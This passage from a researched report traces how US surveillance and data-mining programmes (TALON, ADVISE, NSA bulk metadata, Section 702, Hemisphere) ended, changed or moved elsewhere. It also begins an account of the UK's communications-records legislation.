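In DefenceTalk's *Defense Department to Close Talon System*, a Pentagon spokesman, Colonel Gary Keck, later attributed the closure to this decline in reporting and said TALON no longer had analytical value. His explanation left out why reporting had fallen. The under secretary for intelligence was franker when he asked for the closure in April 2007. According to the inspector general, he cited both the programme's poor results over the past year and its image in Congress and the press.

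TALON closed on 17 September 2007, but threat reporting continued. In *DoD to Implement Interim Threat Reporting Procedures* (2007), the Department of Defense told staff to send their reports to Guardian, an FBI system, until it chose a permanent replacement. Keck said in another DefenceTalk report that collecting information about threats "will not stop". In May 2010 the Pentagon chose eGuardian, the FBI's unclassified version of Guardian, and a later Department of Defense instruction made it the only unclassified channel for such reports.

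The new system, eGuardian, had better rules. The Department of Defense's *DOD to Implement New Suspicious Activity Reporting System* (2010) promised that only trained staff would enter reports, and that reviewers would keep out any based solely on someone's race, religion or exercise of free speech. Reviewers applying that rule should reject a report like the one on the Lake Worth meeting. But eGuardian shares reports far more widely than TALON did, with state and local police across the country as well as the FBI's terrorism task forces, so a mistaken report could spread further.

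According to Fox News' *New Program Will Boost Security at Military Bases*, eGuardian held more than 5,700 such reports by 2010. The FBI had opened 96 investigations since the system's launch in January 2009, about one for every 60 reports, and arrests had followed in five cases. The figures cover all police users, because the Pentagon was only then joining.

CIFA closed in August 2008. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, took over many of its functions in a new centre that also managed human spying. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the new centre, unlike CIFA, could not do police work. Officials were open about the continuity. At the launch, transcribed in the DIA's *Media Roundtable About the Establishment of the Defense Counterintelligence and Human Intelligence* (2008), they introduced two former CIFA employees as senior leaders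 of the centre. Toby Sullivan, the Pentagon's director of counterintelligence, told reporters that "Talon really was a good idea".

Sullivan also said that CIFA had copied the data to disk and locked it in a safe, and that the disks were now at DIA. He said the Pentagon had kept them to answer questions from Congress and that analysts had no access. There is a reasonable case for keeping them, since destroying the reports would have destroyed the evidence of what CIFA had collected. But closing the programme did not remove anyone's name from the government's files.

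In June 2010 DIA announced a new set of files, Foreign Intelligence and Counterintelligence Operation Records, in the Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2010). Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Revives Spy Database* (2010) reported that this was TALON under another name and would probably inherit TALON's records. The blog emptywheel quoted a more careful news report, which said only that the new set of files "appears to be a successor".

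The claim that DIA restarted TALON remains unproven, although DIA inherited CIFA's staff, many of its functions and the old disks. The Department of Defense's *Foreign Intelligence and Counterintelligence Operation Records* (2012) covers anyone "involved in, or of interest to" the Pentagon's intelligence operations, which could include a protester if an analyst took an interest. But it describes files on intelligence work in general, while TALON collected suspicions reported by guards and citizens, a task that had gone to the FBI.

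### ADVISE

ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight, and Semantic Enhancement) most resembled TIA. Homeland Security's research branch started it in 2003, the year Congress cancelled Poindexter's programme. The software turned records into a network linking people, places and events, so that analysts could look for connections nobody had noticed. Its designers planned for a quadrillion items of data.

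Newspapers reported in 2006 and 2007 that ADVISE would search financial and telephone records, emails, blogs and web searches covering everyone in the United States. It was never clear how much of this the department intended. ADVISE was a set of tools that different agencies could load with their own data, so its effect on privacy depended on what each agency put in. Because the tools were built to take any data, the public could not know how far their use would extend.

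Auditors did more than protesters to stop Homeland Security's ADVISE programme. Early in 2007 GAO warned that ADVISE could wrongly connect innocent people with crime or terrorism, and the department suspended the pilot tests. Its inspector general then found that the pilots had used real people's information without the required privacy safeguards. The department abandoned ADVISE in September 2007, after spending about $42 million.

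No later programme is known to have taken over ADVISE's software, staff or budget, so "ended" is the best description, though an imperfect one. The department explained that commercial products could now do similar work at lower cost, which was a reason to stop developing its own tool but no reason to stop using such tools.

### The other 199 projects

These four programmes were a small part of the government's work with data. GAO's *Data Mining*, published in May 2004, lists 199 projects at 52 agencies, of which 131 were running and 68 were planned. Carlson had reported this count as nearly 200. The list omits CAPPS II, MATRIX, TALON and ADVISE, which would make up about 2 per cent of the total if they were added.

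The omissions show how hard it was to count such projects. MATRIX belonged to the states, so GAO mentioned it only as background. GAO did not survey CIFA separately. Homeland Security's research branch told GAO it had no data mining running or planned, although ADVISE was already under way. The omission of CAPPS II is harder to explain. Officials may have thought that scoring passengers fell outside GAO's definition of data mining, which was the use of database technology to uncover hidden patterns and predict results. Homeland Security also never replied when GAO asked it to check its entries.

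Most of the 199 projects would not have worried anyone. The Navy was analysing ships' parts to predict which would fail, NASA had 21 projects on scientific data, and the Interior Department had found that accidents at oil and gas sites peak on Thursday mornings. But 122 projects used personal information, and 36 of those took it from private companies, including credit reports and card transactions.

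A fairer comparison is with the 14 projects meant to analyse intelligence or detect terrorists. Ten of these used personal information, and five of the ten also used private-sector data. Several already did work that sounded much like that of the programmes people were protesting against.

| Project | Agency | What it did | Private-sector data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity K2 Enterprise | Defense Intelligence Agency | Searched intelligence and the internet for foreign terrorists and Americans connected to them | Yes |
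| Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force | FBI | Combined government and public data to find people who had entered the country unlawfully | Yes |
| Investigative Data Warehouse | FBI | Searched many sources at once for terrorists, criminals and their relationships | No |
| Project Strikeback | Department of Education | Compared the department's records with the FBI's to find anomalies | No |

All four were in operation by the spring of 2004. The FBI's warehouse let an agent search many databases with one query, which had been the purpose of Genisys. GAO's account does not connect it to DARPA's work, and the FBI was searching for criminals as well as terrorists. But the warehouse was running on real records within months of the vote that stopped Genisys.

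The true number of projects was probably higher than 199, because seven of the 128 agencies GAO surveyed did not answer. They included the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Army, the agencies most likely to have such projects.

Less notorious programmes also neglected privacy rules. GAO's *Data Mining* (2005) examined five federal projects in more depth and found that the agencies had taken important steps to protect personal information but still failed to comply in significant ways.

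## The National Security Agency's phone and email records

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, was one of the seven agencies that never answered GAO's survey of data mining. President Bush had ordered it to begin a secret programme in October 2001 that included collecting records of Americans' phone calls and emails in bulk. Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries have since made this the best documented American mass-data programme. Its parts ended at different times and for different reasons, so comparing them helps separate the effect of public outcry from other causes.

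### From presidential orders to court orders

Bush authorised the NSA to intercept the content of certain international communications and to collect metadata on telephone calls and internet messages in bulk, both without a warrant. He renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days, each time finding that the emergency continued. Some members of Congress knew about the programme, as did the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve surveillance under the 1978 act.

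The inspectors general of five agencies wrote in their *Unclassified Report on the Presidents Surveillance Program* (2009) that the programme became "less a temporary response" to the attacks and "more a permanent surveillance tool". They also found that it had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a newspaper summary in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office.

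Bulk collection of internet metadata stopped for the first time in March 2004. Justice Department lawyers had spent months reassessing the programme and doubted they could defend all of it, so Bush halted that part. The public knew nothing about it. About four months later, in July, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the surveillance court let the NSA start again, under a section of the 1978 act written for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. She limited collection to channels relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages, and analysts could search only from an account they had reason to suspect.

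The agency continued to collect telephone records on the president's authority until May 2006, when the court approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court accepted that nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies were relevant because terrorists' calls would be among them.

Congress openly legalised a version of the content interception in Bush's programme, first in the temporary Protect America Act of 2007 and then in 2008 in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. "Legalised" describes the metadata collection less well, because the court's orders were secret and nobody reading the Patriot Act could have guessed that it allowed the government to collect a large part of the nation's call records.

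### How one telephone number leads to 420,000 others

The NSA kept the call records for five years. An analyst started with a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had approved after finding a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The software then listed every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with a first-hop number (the second hop), and every number in contact with a second-hop number (the third hop).

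If each number has 75 contacts and none overlap, the first hop brings in 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 5,625 × 75 = 421,875. A person at the third hop might be a patient of a dentist whose office once phoned the suspect's cousin. One search covers more than 420,000 telephone numbers, and the analyst can see the complete calling records of everyone in the first two hops.

The NSA searched from about 300 seed numbers in 2012. On the same assumptions, those searches would have covered over 120 million numbers. The real total could have been much smaller, because people who know each other share contacts, or larger if the suspects and their contacts each called more than 75 numbers.

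Every search of the NSA's main database of these records began with a particular number, and the NSA stated on that basis that it did not run pattern-based searches on the records. In 2012, however, the court approved a system that ran all the approved seeds automatically and copied everything within three hops into a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that were not under suspicion and methods other than following contacts. The court did not require a log of those searches, although other NSA rules may have. DARPA's researchers, by contrast, had planned for TIA to keep an unalterable record of every query.

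### What replaced the email records

The NSA stopped collecting email records in bulk inside the United States in December 2011, a year and a half before the public learned of the programme. In 2013, officials said they had closed it for "operational and resource reasons". Savage (2015), in *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program*, showed that this explanation left out the fact that the agency had found a way to replace the programme. After The New York Times sued, the NSA (2015) released ten redacted documents, including a report by its inspector general. The main passage, quoted in The Washington Times (2015), states that "other authorities can satisfy certain foreign intelligence requirements" that the email programme "had been designed to meet".

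Savage describes two such authorities. One was Section 702, which let the NSA obtain foreigners' emails, including those they exchanged with Americans. The other covered collection abroad. An email between two people in Ohio may pass through a cable or data centre in another country, where the NSA can copy its metadata without asking the surveillance court. Until November 2010, the agency barred analysts from following chains of contacts through Americans' data gathered this way. A year after lifting that ban, it no longer needed the domestic programme.

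The NSA collects data abroad under Executive Order 12333, which has set the rules for intelligence work since 1981. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the order lets agencies collect in bulk without naming a target or being supervised by a judge. Under one programme, the NSA stored the content of nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas for 30 days at a time.

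The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the Special Study of NSA's Purge of Pen Register* (2016) concludes that the agency destroyed the old email data before its court authority expired on 9 December 2011. The finding covers the systems, databases and backups that the agency disclosed to the inspectors, so it depends on how complete that disclosure was.

Emptywheel's *The NSA (Said It) Ate Its Illegal Domestic Content Homework* suggests a different motive for the closure. The agency may have shut the programme hastily because Judge John Bates of the surveillance court had ruled in October 2011 on content it had collected illegally. The two explanations are compatible, since court supervision had made the domestic programme troublesome and the agency had found a way to do without it.

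The domestic database ended, but its function moved to sources with less oversight. Public outcry cannot have caused either change, because outsiders did not know the database existed.

### Snowden and the telephone records

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian revealed the telephone programme, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, then examined the programme with access to classified files.

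In January 2014 the board reported that it had not found "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might well have found anyway. In the first three years under court orders, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers, but the programme's leads mostly duplicated what the FBI was already finding.

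The programme's defenders had two better arguments. They said the records could show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. The board accepted this but questioned whether it justified collecting everyone's records. Defenders also said the programme might have exposed the hijacker Khalid al Mihdhar, who had telephoned Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that agencies missed him because they failed to share files, and that they could have obtained his call records without collecting everyone else's.

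Three of the board's five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling all of them "relevant" made the word meaningless. The section covered records a company already held, but the court was ordering companies to supply new ones every day. The section also allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

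In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York reached a similar view of the law in a case brought by the ACLU. According to *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026), Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended indiscriminate collection but still let the government obtain a very large number of domestic call records. NSA analysts lost access to the old database on 29 November 2015. The agency promised to destroy the records as soon as the lawsuits over them allowed.

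### A narrower system that still collected too much

Under the new law, the telephone companies kept the records. The NSA had to show the surveillance court a reasonable suspicion about a specific phone number, and the companies then supplied records for up to two hops instead of three. In the earlier example, where each person has 75 contacts, dropping the third hop cuts the phone numbers covered by one search from more than 427,000 to about 5,700.

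The official counts were far higher than one would expect from that example. The 2018 figures come from FCW's reporting, and those for the two earlier years from ODNI's annual transparency reports.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

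These are records of calls, not people, and the NSA said some were duplicates. But if each target in 2018 had only 75 contacts, the total would come to more than half a million records per contact. Some targets must have used many numbers, or been in touch with very busy ones, such as a company's switchboard. The law had narrowed the programme by limiting where a search could start and how many steps it could take, but it did not limit the number of records a search could return.

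The new arrangement was also unreliable. In May 2018 the NSA began deleting every call record it had received under the 2015 law, because companies had sent some records it had no right to hold and it could not separate them from the rest. More errors followed, and the agency stopped using the system in early 2019.

Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, two members of the oversight board, wrote in a statement attached to its 2020 PCLOB report that the programme had cost over $100 million in three years and that the errors recurred despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them. The board counted 15 intelligence reports based on the records, or nearly $7 million for each. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to look into a person but take no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation.

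The Trump administration was willing to give up the telephone programme but wanted to keep the power to restart it. It asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, while senior members of both parties wanted to end the programme, according to FCW. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, but neither became law, and the relevant part of section 215 expired on 15 March 2020.

Nobody has documented a revival of the domestic programme since then, so "ended" is the right description, with the usual caution about a secret agency. Herchenroeder (2020) reported one reason for caution in *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order*. That March, Senator Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said the president could use Executive Order 12333 to carry out such surveillance without Congress. The board had studied how agencies use that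 order, but it refused to publish its detailed report, on instructions from intelligence officials. The police also had Hemisphere, a separate telephone-records programme that the 2015 law did not affect.

### Outcry, low value and technical failure

Public outcry explains the 2015 change much better than the 2019 closure. The bulk programme had achieved very little, yet officials asked the court to renew it every 90 days and judges kept agreeing. Its low value became a reason to stop only after officials had to defend it in public.

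The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had wanted to drop the phone records programme before Snowden's leak because they thought it cost too much for what it found. Without the leak, it might have closed quietly, as the email programme did. After the leak, the agency's leaders defended it to Congress without mentioning the internal doubts. The outcry may, for a time, have made it harder for the agency to admit that the programme was not worth keeping.

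By 2019 the protests had faded, and the NSA stopped the phone records programme because the records were unreliable and rarely useful. But the protests had contributed indirectly by producing a law that made the agency depend on records telephone companies kept for their own purposes, which proved hard to use for intelligence. The law also required the government to publish yearly counts, and its expiry date forced Congress to decide whether to continue the programme. A secret programme with the same faults could have lasted much longer.

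### Section 702 expires but collection continues

Section 702 lets the government collect calls, emails and other messages from US companies if the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. The NSA does not need a separate court order for each target, and there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The government also collects messages that Americans send to a target. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans this affects.

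The most disputed practice comes afterwards, when FBI agents search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. Just Security notes that the surveillance court called the FBI's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread", and that agents had looked up political donors and people arrested at protests. In 2024 Congress added stricter approval procedures to the law. FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) show searches about Americans falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rising to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI called the rise slight, although it was about a third. The practice has clearly narrowed, but agents still don't need a judge's permission.

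Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* gave the date as 20 April 2026. As it approached, members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement, and Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) welcomed a ten-day extension as more time to win that requirement. Congress then extended the law again, to 12 June.

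The renewal of Section 702 failed partly because of a dispute over an appointment. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. The House rejected an extension on 11 June and, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, left Washington for a scheduled recess. The lapse was the first since Congress passed the law in 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

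Collection continued because the law lets surveillance approvals outlast the power to grant them. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification, which sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. If the court approves it, the government can direct companies to hand over messages for up to a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date, even if the section that allowed it is no longer in force.

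The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, so collection can run until March 2027. The court approves procedures rather than individual targets, so agencies can presumably add new targets in the meantime. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The clause also preserves their protection against lawsuits. In a 2008 precedent, the court ruled that a directive issued under the Protect America Act still bound a company that had resisted it, even though the act had expired.

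The surveillance can therefore continue for up to a year after Congress lets the law expire. This weakens the usual argument for renewing the law in a hurry, that the country would lose the intelligence on the day of the deadline. The 2003 ban on TIA, by contrast, cut off the money at once but exempted some of the tools.

After March 2027 the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the person is a foreign power or its agent. The court probably could not handle hundreds of thousands of such applications, and many present targets would probably not meet the test. On 6 June, before the law lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap,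 according to the Congressional Research Service. If that happened, the work would move to an authority that Congress does not have to renew.

### Where renewal stands in December 2026

Some senior Democrats support Section 702. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Democratic staff of the House Intelligence Committee, reports that Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. That is much stronger evidence of use than there ever was for the telephone programme. It does not show how many of those articles depended on Section 702 alone, or how many needed a search for an American's messages.

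In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to do this before the new Congress meets in January by attaching it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, so a simple renewal will be harder to pass next year. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicts "a very different 702" if Congress waits (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He and Senator Mark Warner are pressing for renewal before January, and privacy advocates accuse them of ignoring the voters (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

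The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations objected on 12 November to adding the law to the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. The warrant requirement they want would cover only searches about Americans. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, gives no later decision.

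## The Hemisphere phone-records programme

When Congress narrowed the NSA's access to telephone records in 2015, it left the Hemisphere programme alone. The government never held Hemisphere's database. Detectives and federal agents sent a telephone number to AT&T, whose employees searched the company's own call records.

Wyden (2023) described the programme in a letter urging Attorney General Merrick Garland to release more information about it. He attached an undated paper from the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, which had helped to pay for Hemisphere. *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, covers the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the programme's largest federal customer. The DEA and another government body kept much of the review's chapter on Hemisphere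 secret until March 2025.

### How a search worked

To request a search, an officer filled in a form and attached a subpoena, a legal demand for records. Many agencies can issue subpoenas without a judge's approval, although California and Texas required a court order for these searches. At the DEA, a supervisor had to agree that the records were "relevant or material" to a drug investigation, but the officer did not have to justify the request in writing. An AT&T analyst then searched the company's records and could reply within 48 hours. DEA staff told the inspector general that other telephone companies took one to three months.

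The basic report listed every number in contact with the suspect's phone, usually over the previous 90 days, with the date, time and length of each call. It could also rank the numbers the suspect called most, flag calls to or from a prison, and give the city, state or country of some mobile calls. Other searches looked for a suspect's additional phones, or for a new phone that had replaced a discarded one. The public documents do not describe the method, but it presumably involved comparing the suspect's calls with other people's. One DEA analyst thought Hemisphere identified relevant numbers about 80 per cent of the time, but the inspector general could not confirm that figure.

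According to government slides that Wyden cited, AT&T could also supply the call records of everyone who had been in contact with the suspect. In August 2008 the DEA barred its staff from using a single subpoena to obtain these contacts' records. The inspector general found no sign that staff had broken the rule, but several employees closely involved with Hemisphere had never seen it.

According to the slides, AT&T added 4 billion records a day to the database, which went back to 1987. The NSA, by comparison, kept its call records for five years. AT&T carries calls for other telephone companies, so the database included people who had never been its customers. EPIC's *Data Analytical Services (DAS) Program* (2023) adds that a search could find calls made only an hour earlier.

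### Secrecy and exposure

Instructors told officers to keep Hemisphere out of official files and court documents. An officer who found a useful number would send an ordinary subpoena to the suspect's telephone company and use the company's records as evidence instead. Police call this "parallel construction", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls it "evidence laundering". The inspector general saw nothing inherently wrong with the practice, which resembles checking a confidential tip, but warned that it must not stop prosecutors from meeting their duty to disclose evidence to defendants.

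The secrecy made defendants unlikely to learn of the programme and challenge it. The programme became public through what EFF describes as luck. An activist in Seattle came across it, apparently because a local police agency had released the slides in response to a records request. The New York Times reported the story in September 2013, three months after the first Snowden disclosures.

### A new name and the same source of money

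The drug-policy office's paper calls the service Data Analytical Services and notes only in a footnote that it was known as Hemisphere from 2009 through 2013. The paper also lists how much the office awarded for it each year.

| Year | Award for the service, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,400 |
| 2010 | 1,450 |
| 2011 | 1,000 |
| 2012 | 500 |
| 2013–2016 | None, but some regional task forces bought the service directly |
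| 2017 | 300 |
| 2018 | 300 |
| 2019 | 485 |
| 2020 | 485 |
| 2021 | None, but money left over from 2020 paid for the service |
| 2022 | 270 |

The awards total $6.19 million, with $4.35 million for 2009–2012 and $1.84 million for 2017–2022. The full cost was higher. The inspector general found that AT&T had developed Hemisphere on its own initiative and that police began using it in March 2007, two years before the table starts. The drug-policy office provided about $1 million in 2007, and the DEA added roughly $350,000 in 2011 and 2012 to cover shortfalls.

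Central funding stopped in the year the programme became public, which suggests the publicity had some effect. But the awards had already fallen by about two-thirds between 2010 and 2012, when few outsiders knew of Hemisphere. The end of central funding also changed less than the table suggests, because by 2016 the regional task forces were paying AT&T's analysts out of their own grants, which came from the same White House office.

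Hemisphere shrank because it was short of money. One of its three centres closed, and the number of AT&T analysts fell from six to two. By late 2022 a single analyst in Atlanta was handling every request in the country.

### How a grant avoided a privacy review

If a federal agency such as the DEA had paid AT&T directly, Wyden wrote, the Justice Department would have had to complete a privacy impact assessment and publish the findings. DARPA had neglected to do this kind of study for TIA. Instead, the drug-policy office gave a grant to the Houston High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area, which paid AT&T. Because the federal money passed through a grant, the requirement did not apply. The Houston body is one of 33 that distribute federal anti-drug money regionally, each with a governing board made up entirely of law enforcement officials.

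The grant may not be the whole explanation, since the DEA also contributed its own money in 2011 and 2012. EPIC sued for the DEA's privacy assessments and received none on Hemisphere. EPIC (2023) accused the government of moving the programme under White House control and renaming it to avoid scrutiny. The new name is much blander, which is consistent with that accusation, although nobody has published a document explaining the choice. However, the White House office had been paying for Hemisphere since 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the programme was moved there to avoid scrutiny.

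### Where the letter and the paper disagree

According to the drug-policy office's paper, Houston and AT&T regularly audited the service to keep it "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations". But the Houston officials who managed the contract told Wyden's staff that searches did not have to concern drugs. Their account is more convincing because they ran the programme and had no obvious reason to claim the rule was looser than it was. EPIC's *Sen. Wyden Reveals New Details about the Massive Hemisphere Surveillance Program* (2023) notes that WIRED magazine found agencies using the service in other kinds of investigation. The DEA's subpoena power covers only drug cases, but other police forces have different powers.

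The letter and the paper also describe 2021 differently. Wyden wrote that the Biden administration paused the funding that year and "quietly restarted" it in 2022. According to the paper, there was no new award in 2021 because leftover money kept the service going. Both accounts can be accurate, because an office can stop making new awards while money from an old one lasts. But nothing in the paper indicates that searches stopped in 2021, so it would be wrong to count that year as a closure.

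### The government's defence

The drug-policy office argued that the service was open only to police with an active investigation and proper legal authority. AT&T checked each request against state law and refused any that did not comply, and the office never saw the results. The DEA told the inspector general that Hemisphere did not belong in a report on bulk data, because a private company ran it and every search had a specific target.

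The distinction is fair, because officials could not browse AT&T's records at will the way NSA analysts could browse the corporate store. But the inspector general replied that the privacy and legal questions "do not disappear" when a company keeps and searches the data for the government. AT&T still had to search other people's records to find a suspect's new phone.

The government's lawyers were also slow to assess whether the searches were legal. A DEA supervisor asked for legal advice in August 2007, soon after Hemisphere's trial phase ended. The agency's lawyers wondered whether a subpoena was enough to obtain the location of mobile calls and asked for more details, which they apparently never received. In 2010 the FBI suspended its own use of Hemisphere over legal concerns. It resumed in 2011 but, on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, barred its staff from receiving location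 data. The DEA continued to receive that data and did not produce a thorough legal assessment until January 2013. The assessment remained a draft, and the inspector general thought it still failed to deal properly with location data.

### The DEA's own call records

The DEA also had its own database, which was much closer to the NSA's. Attorney General William Barr approved the plan in 1992, and from 1993 the agency used subpoenas that named no suspect to get telephone companies' records of every call from the United States to countries it had linked to the drug trade. The list of countries grew from one to many, and the database came to cover billions of calls. It held only metadata, without the callers' names.

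To search the database, an investigator had to show a reasonable suspicion connecting a number with an active case. Not every case concerned drugs; in one, Homeland Security investigators used the database to pursue a suspected breach of the trade embargo on Iran. The DEA told Congress that it could audit every search, but it never did so while the collection was running. It also paid the companies to comply and avoided forcing any that refused, so no judge had to decide whether the subpoenas were lawful.

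The Justice Department ordered the DEA to suspend the collection on 5 August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures. The inspector general found no record of who made the decision or why, but thought the NSA controversy and doubts about the DEA's legal authority were both likely reasons. If so, the outcry over the NSA helped halt a DEA programme, even though most of the protesters had never heard of it.

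The DEA asked to restart the collection that September, and the FBI supported the request. Justice Department lawyers sent back more than 30 questions. The DEA said it would need a couple of months to research what "relevant or material" meant, and it withdrew the request in August 2014.

By then the DEA had replaced it. The agency now sent companies lists of numbers connected with particular cases, and the companies searched their own records and returned the matching calls. Congress imposed a similar arrangement on the NSA a year later. The DEA no longer received millions of unrelated people's records, but investigators still got much the same kind of report.

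The checks on the new system were weak. Investigators chose a reason for suspicion from a drop-down list, and the DEA usually accepted a single vague sentence of explanation. When the DEA began auditing requests in 2016, it mainly checked that investigators had picked a reason. The system was still running in 2019.

The DEA ended another bulk collection in September 2013, after the inspector general began asking questions. Since 2008 it had been demanding the names of everyone who bought a certain product, which the public report does not identify, and checking them against police databases. FBI agents had objected that most buyers were innocent, and the FBI refused to take part. In its records, the DEA attributed 131 arrests to the project, out of tens of thousands of purchases. The inspector general considered the arrest figure an overestimate. In 2019 the buyers' details were still on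 DEA computers, and the agency had no plan for deleting them.

### From the drug-policy office to ICE

Hemisphere continued for more than a decade after it was exposed. The less redacted version of the inspector general's report came out on 11 March 2025. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thought its freedom-of-information appeal had prompted the release, while the inspector general cited questions from congressional committees. Cato's writer knew of no public evidence that police had stopped using Hemisphere.

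Officials have since said that federal funding ended in September 2024 and that the programme shut down. *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, reports this account, and Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026) summarises it in more detail. Wyden told 404 Media that the Biden administration closed Hemisphere after he and Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, repeatedly questioned it. He describes pressure from members of Congress, ten years after the public outcry.

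Cox obtained an internal document showing that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is now paying AT&T for access to its "raw data and experienced analysts". According to Bot Mutiny, ICE paid over $2.1 million for 2025 and over $2.2 million more in August 2026, and the contract could eventually pass $10 million. The 2025 payments alone exceeded the drug-policy office's total awards from 2017 to 2022.

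The evidence that Hemisphere moved to ICE is strong, though Cox writes only that the new service "appears to be related" to it. AT&T still provides the service, its analysts still do the searching, and one of the service's names is still Data Analytical Services. ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, was also an established customer. The inspector general had found that the DEA made only about 1.3 times as many Hemisphere requests as the department did. There may have been no real gap after September 2024, because the ICE document describes higher demand for AT&T's data in fiscal 2025, which began on October 1, 2024.

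Wyden calls the new arrangement "a zombie version of Hemisphere". AT&T says it provides information only under valid legal orders, but experts told Cox that a subpoena ICE issues itself is enough. According to the document, a "further significant increase" in use is expected, for a wide range of investigations whose details ICE has blacked out. There is no public evidence that local police can still request searches, so the service may have fewer customers than before, even though ICE is spending far more on it.

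## Two British programmes: communications records and the identity register

British police also obtain call records by sending requests to the companies that hold them. Unlike Hemisphere, this arrangement is based on a detailed public law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament passed after eight years of argument over successive versions of one plan. During the same period, ministers set up a national identity register and then destroyed it.

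### One plan under several names

In 2008 the Labour government began the Interception Modernisation Programme because people were switching from telephone calls to internet services, for which British companies kept few records. Officials considered copying everyone's communications records into a single government database. Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, ruled that out in April 2009 after the idea was strongly criticised. She proposed that telephone and internet companies keep the records themselves, including records of foreign webmail and messaging services whose traffic crossed their networks.

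The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition formed in May 2010 promised to end the storage of internet and email records "without good reason". But it kept the programme in the same department, with the same aim, and renamed it the Communications Capabilities Development Programme.

In June 2012 the Home Office published a draft Communications Data Bill, which opponents called the "snooper's charter". In December a committee of MPs and peers concluded that the bill went much further than it needed to. In April 2013 Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat deputy prime minister, refused to support it, and the Conservatives could not pass it without his party. The first Snowden disclosures came six weeks later, so they cannot explain the bill's defeat.

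Companies were already keeping telephone and email records under a European Union directive. When the EU's highest court struck it down in April 2014, the British government feared that companies would start deleting the records. That July, Parliament passed an emergency law, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, in less than a week. The act kept the existing power to make companies retain records but did not revive the power that had been blocked. It expired at the end of 2016.

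By then the Conservatives had won a majority and no longer needed Clegg's party. Their Investigatory Powers Act brought back much of the 2012 bill, with some important changes.

| | Draft bill, 2012 | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
|---|---|---|
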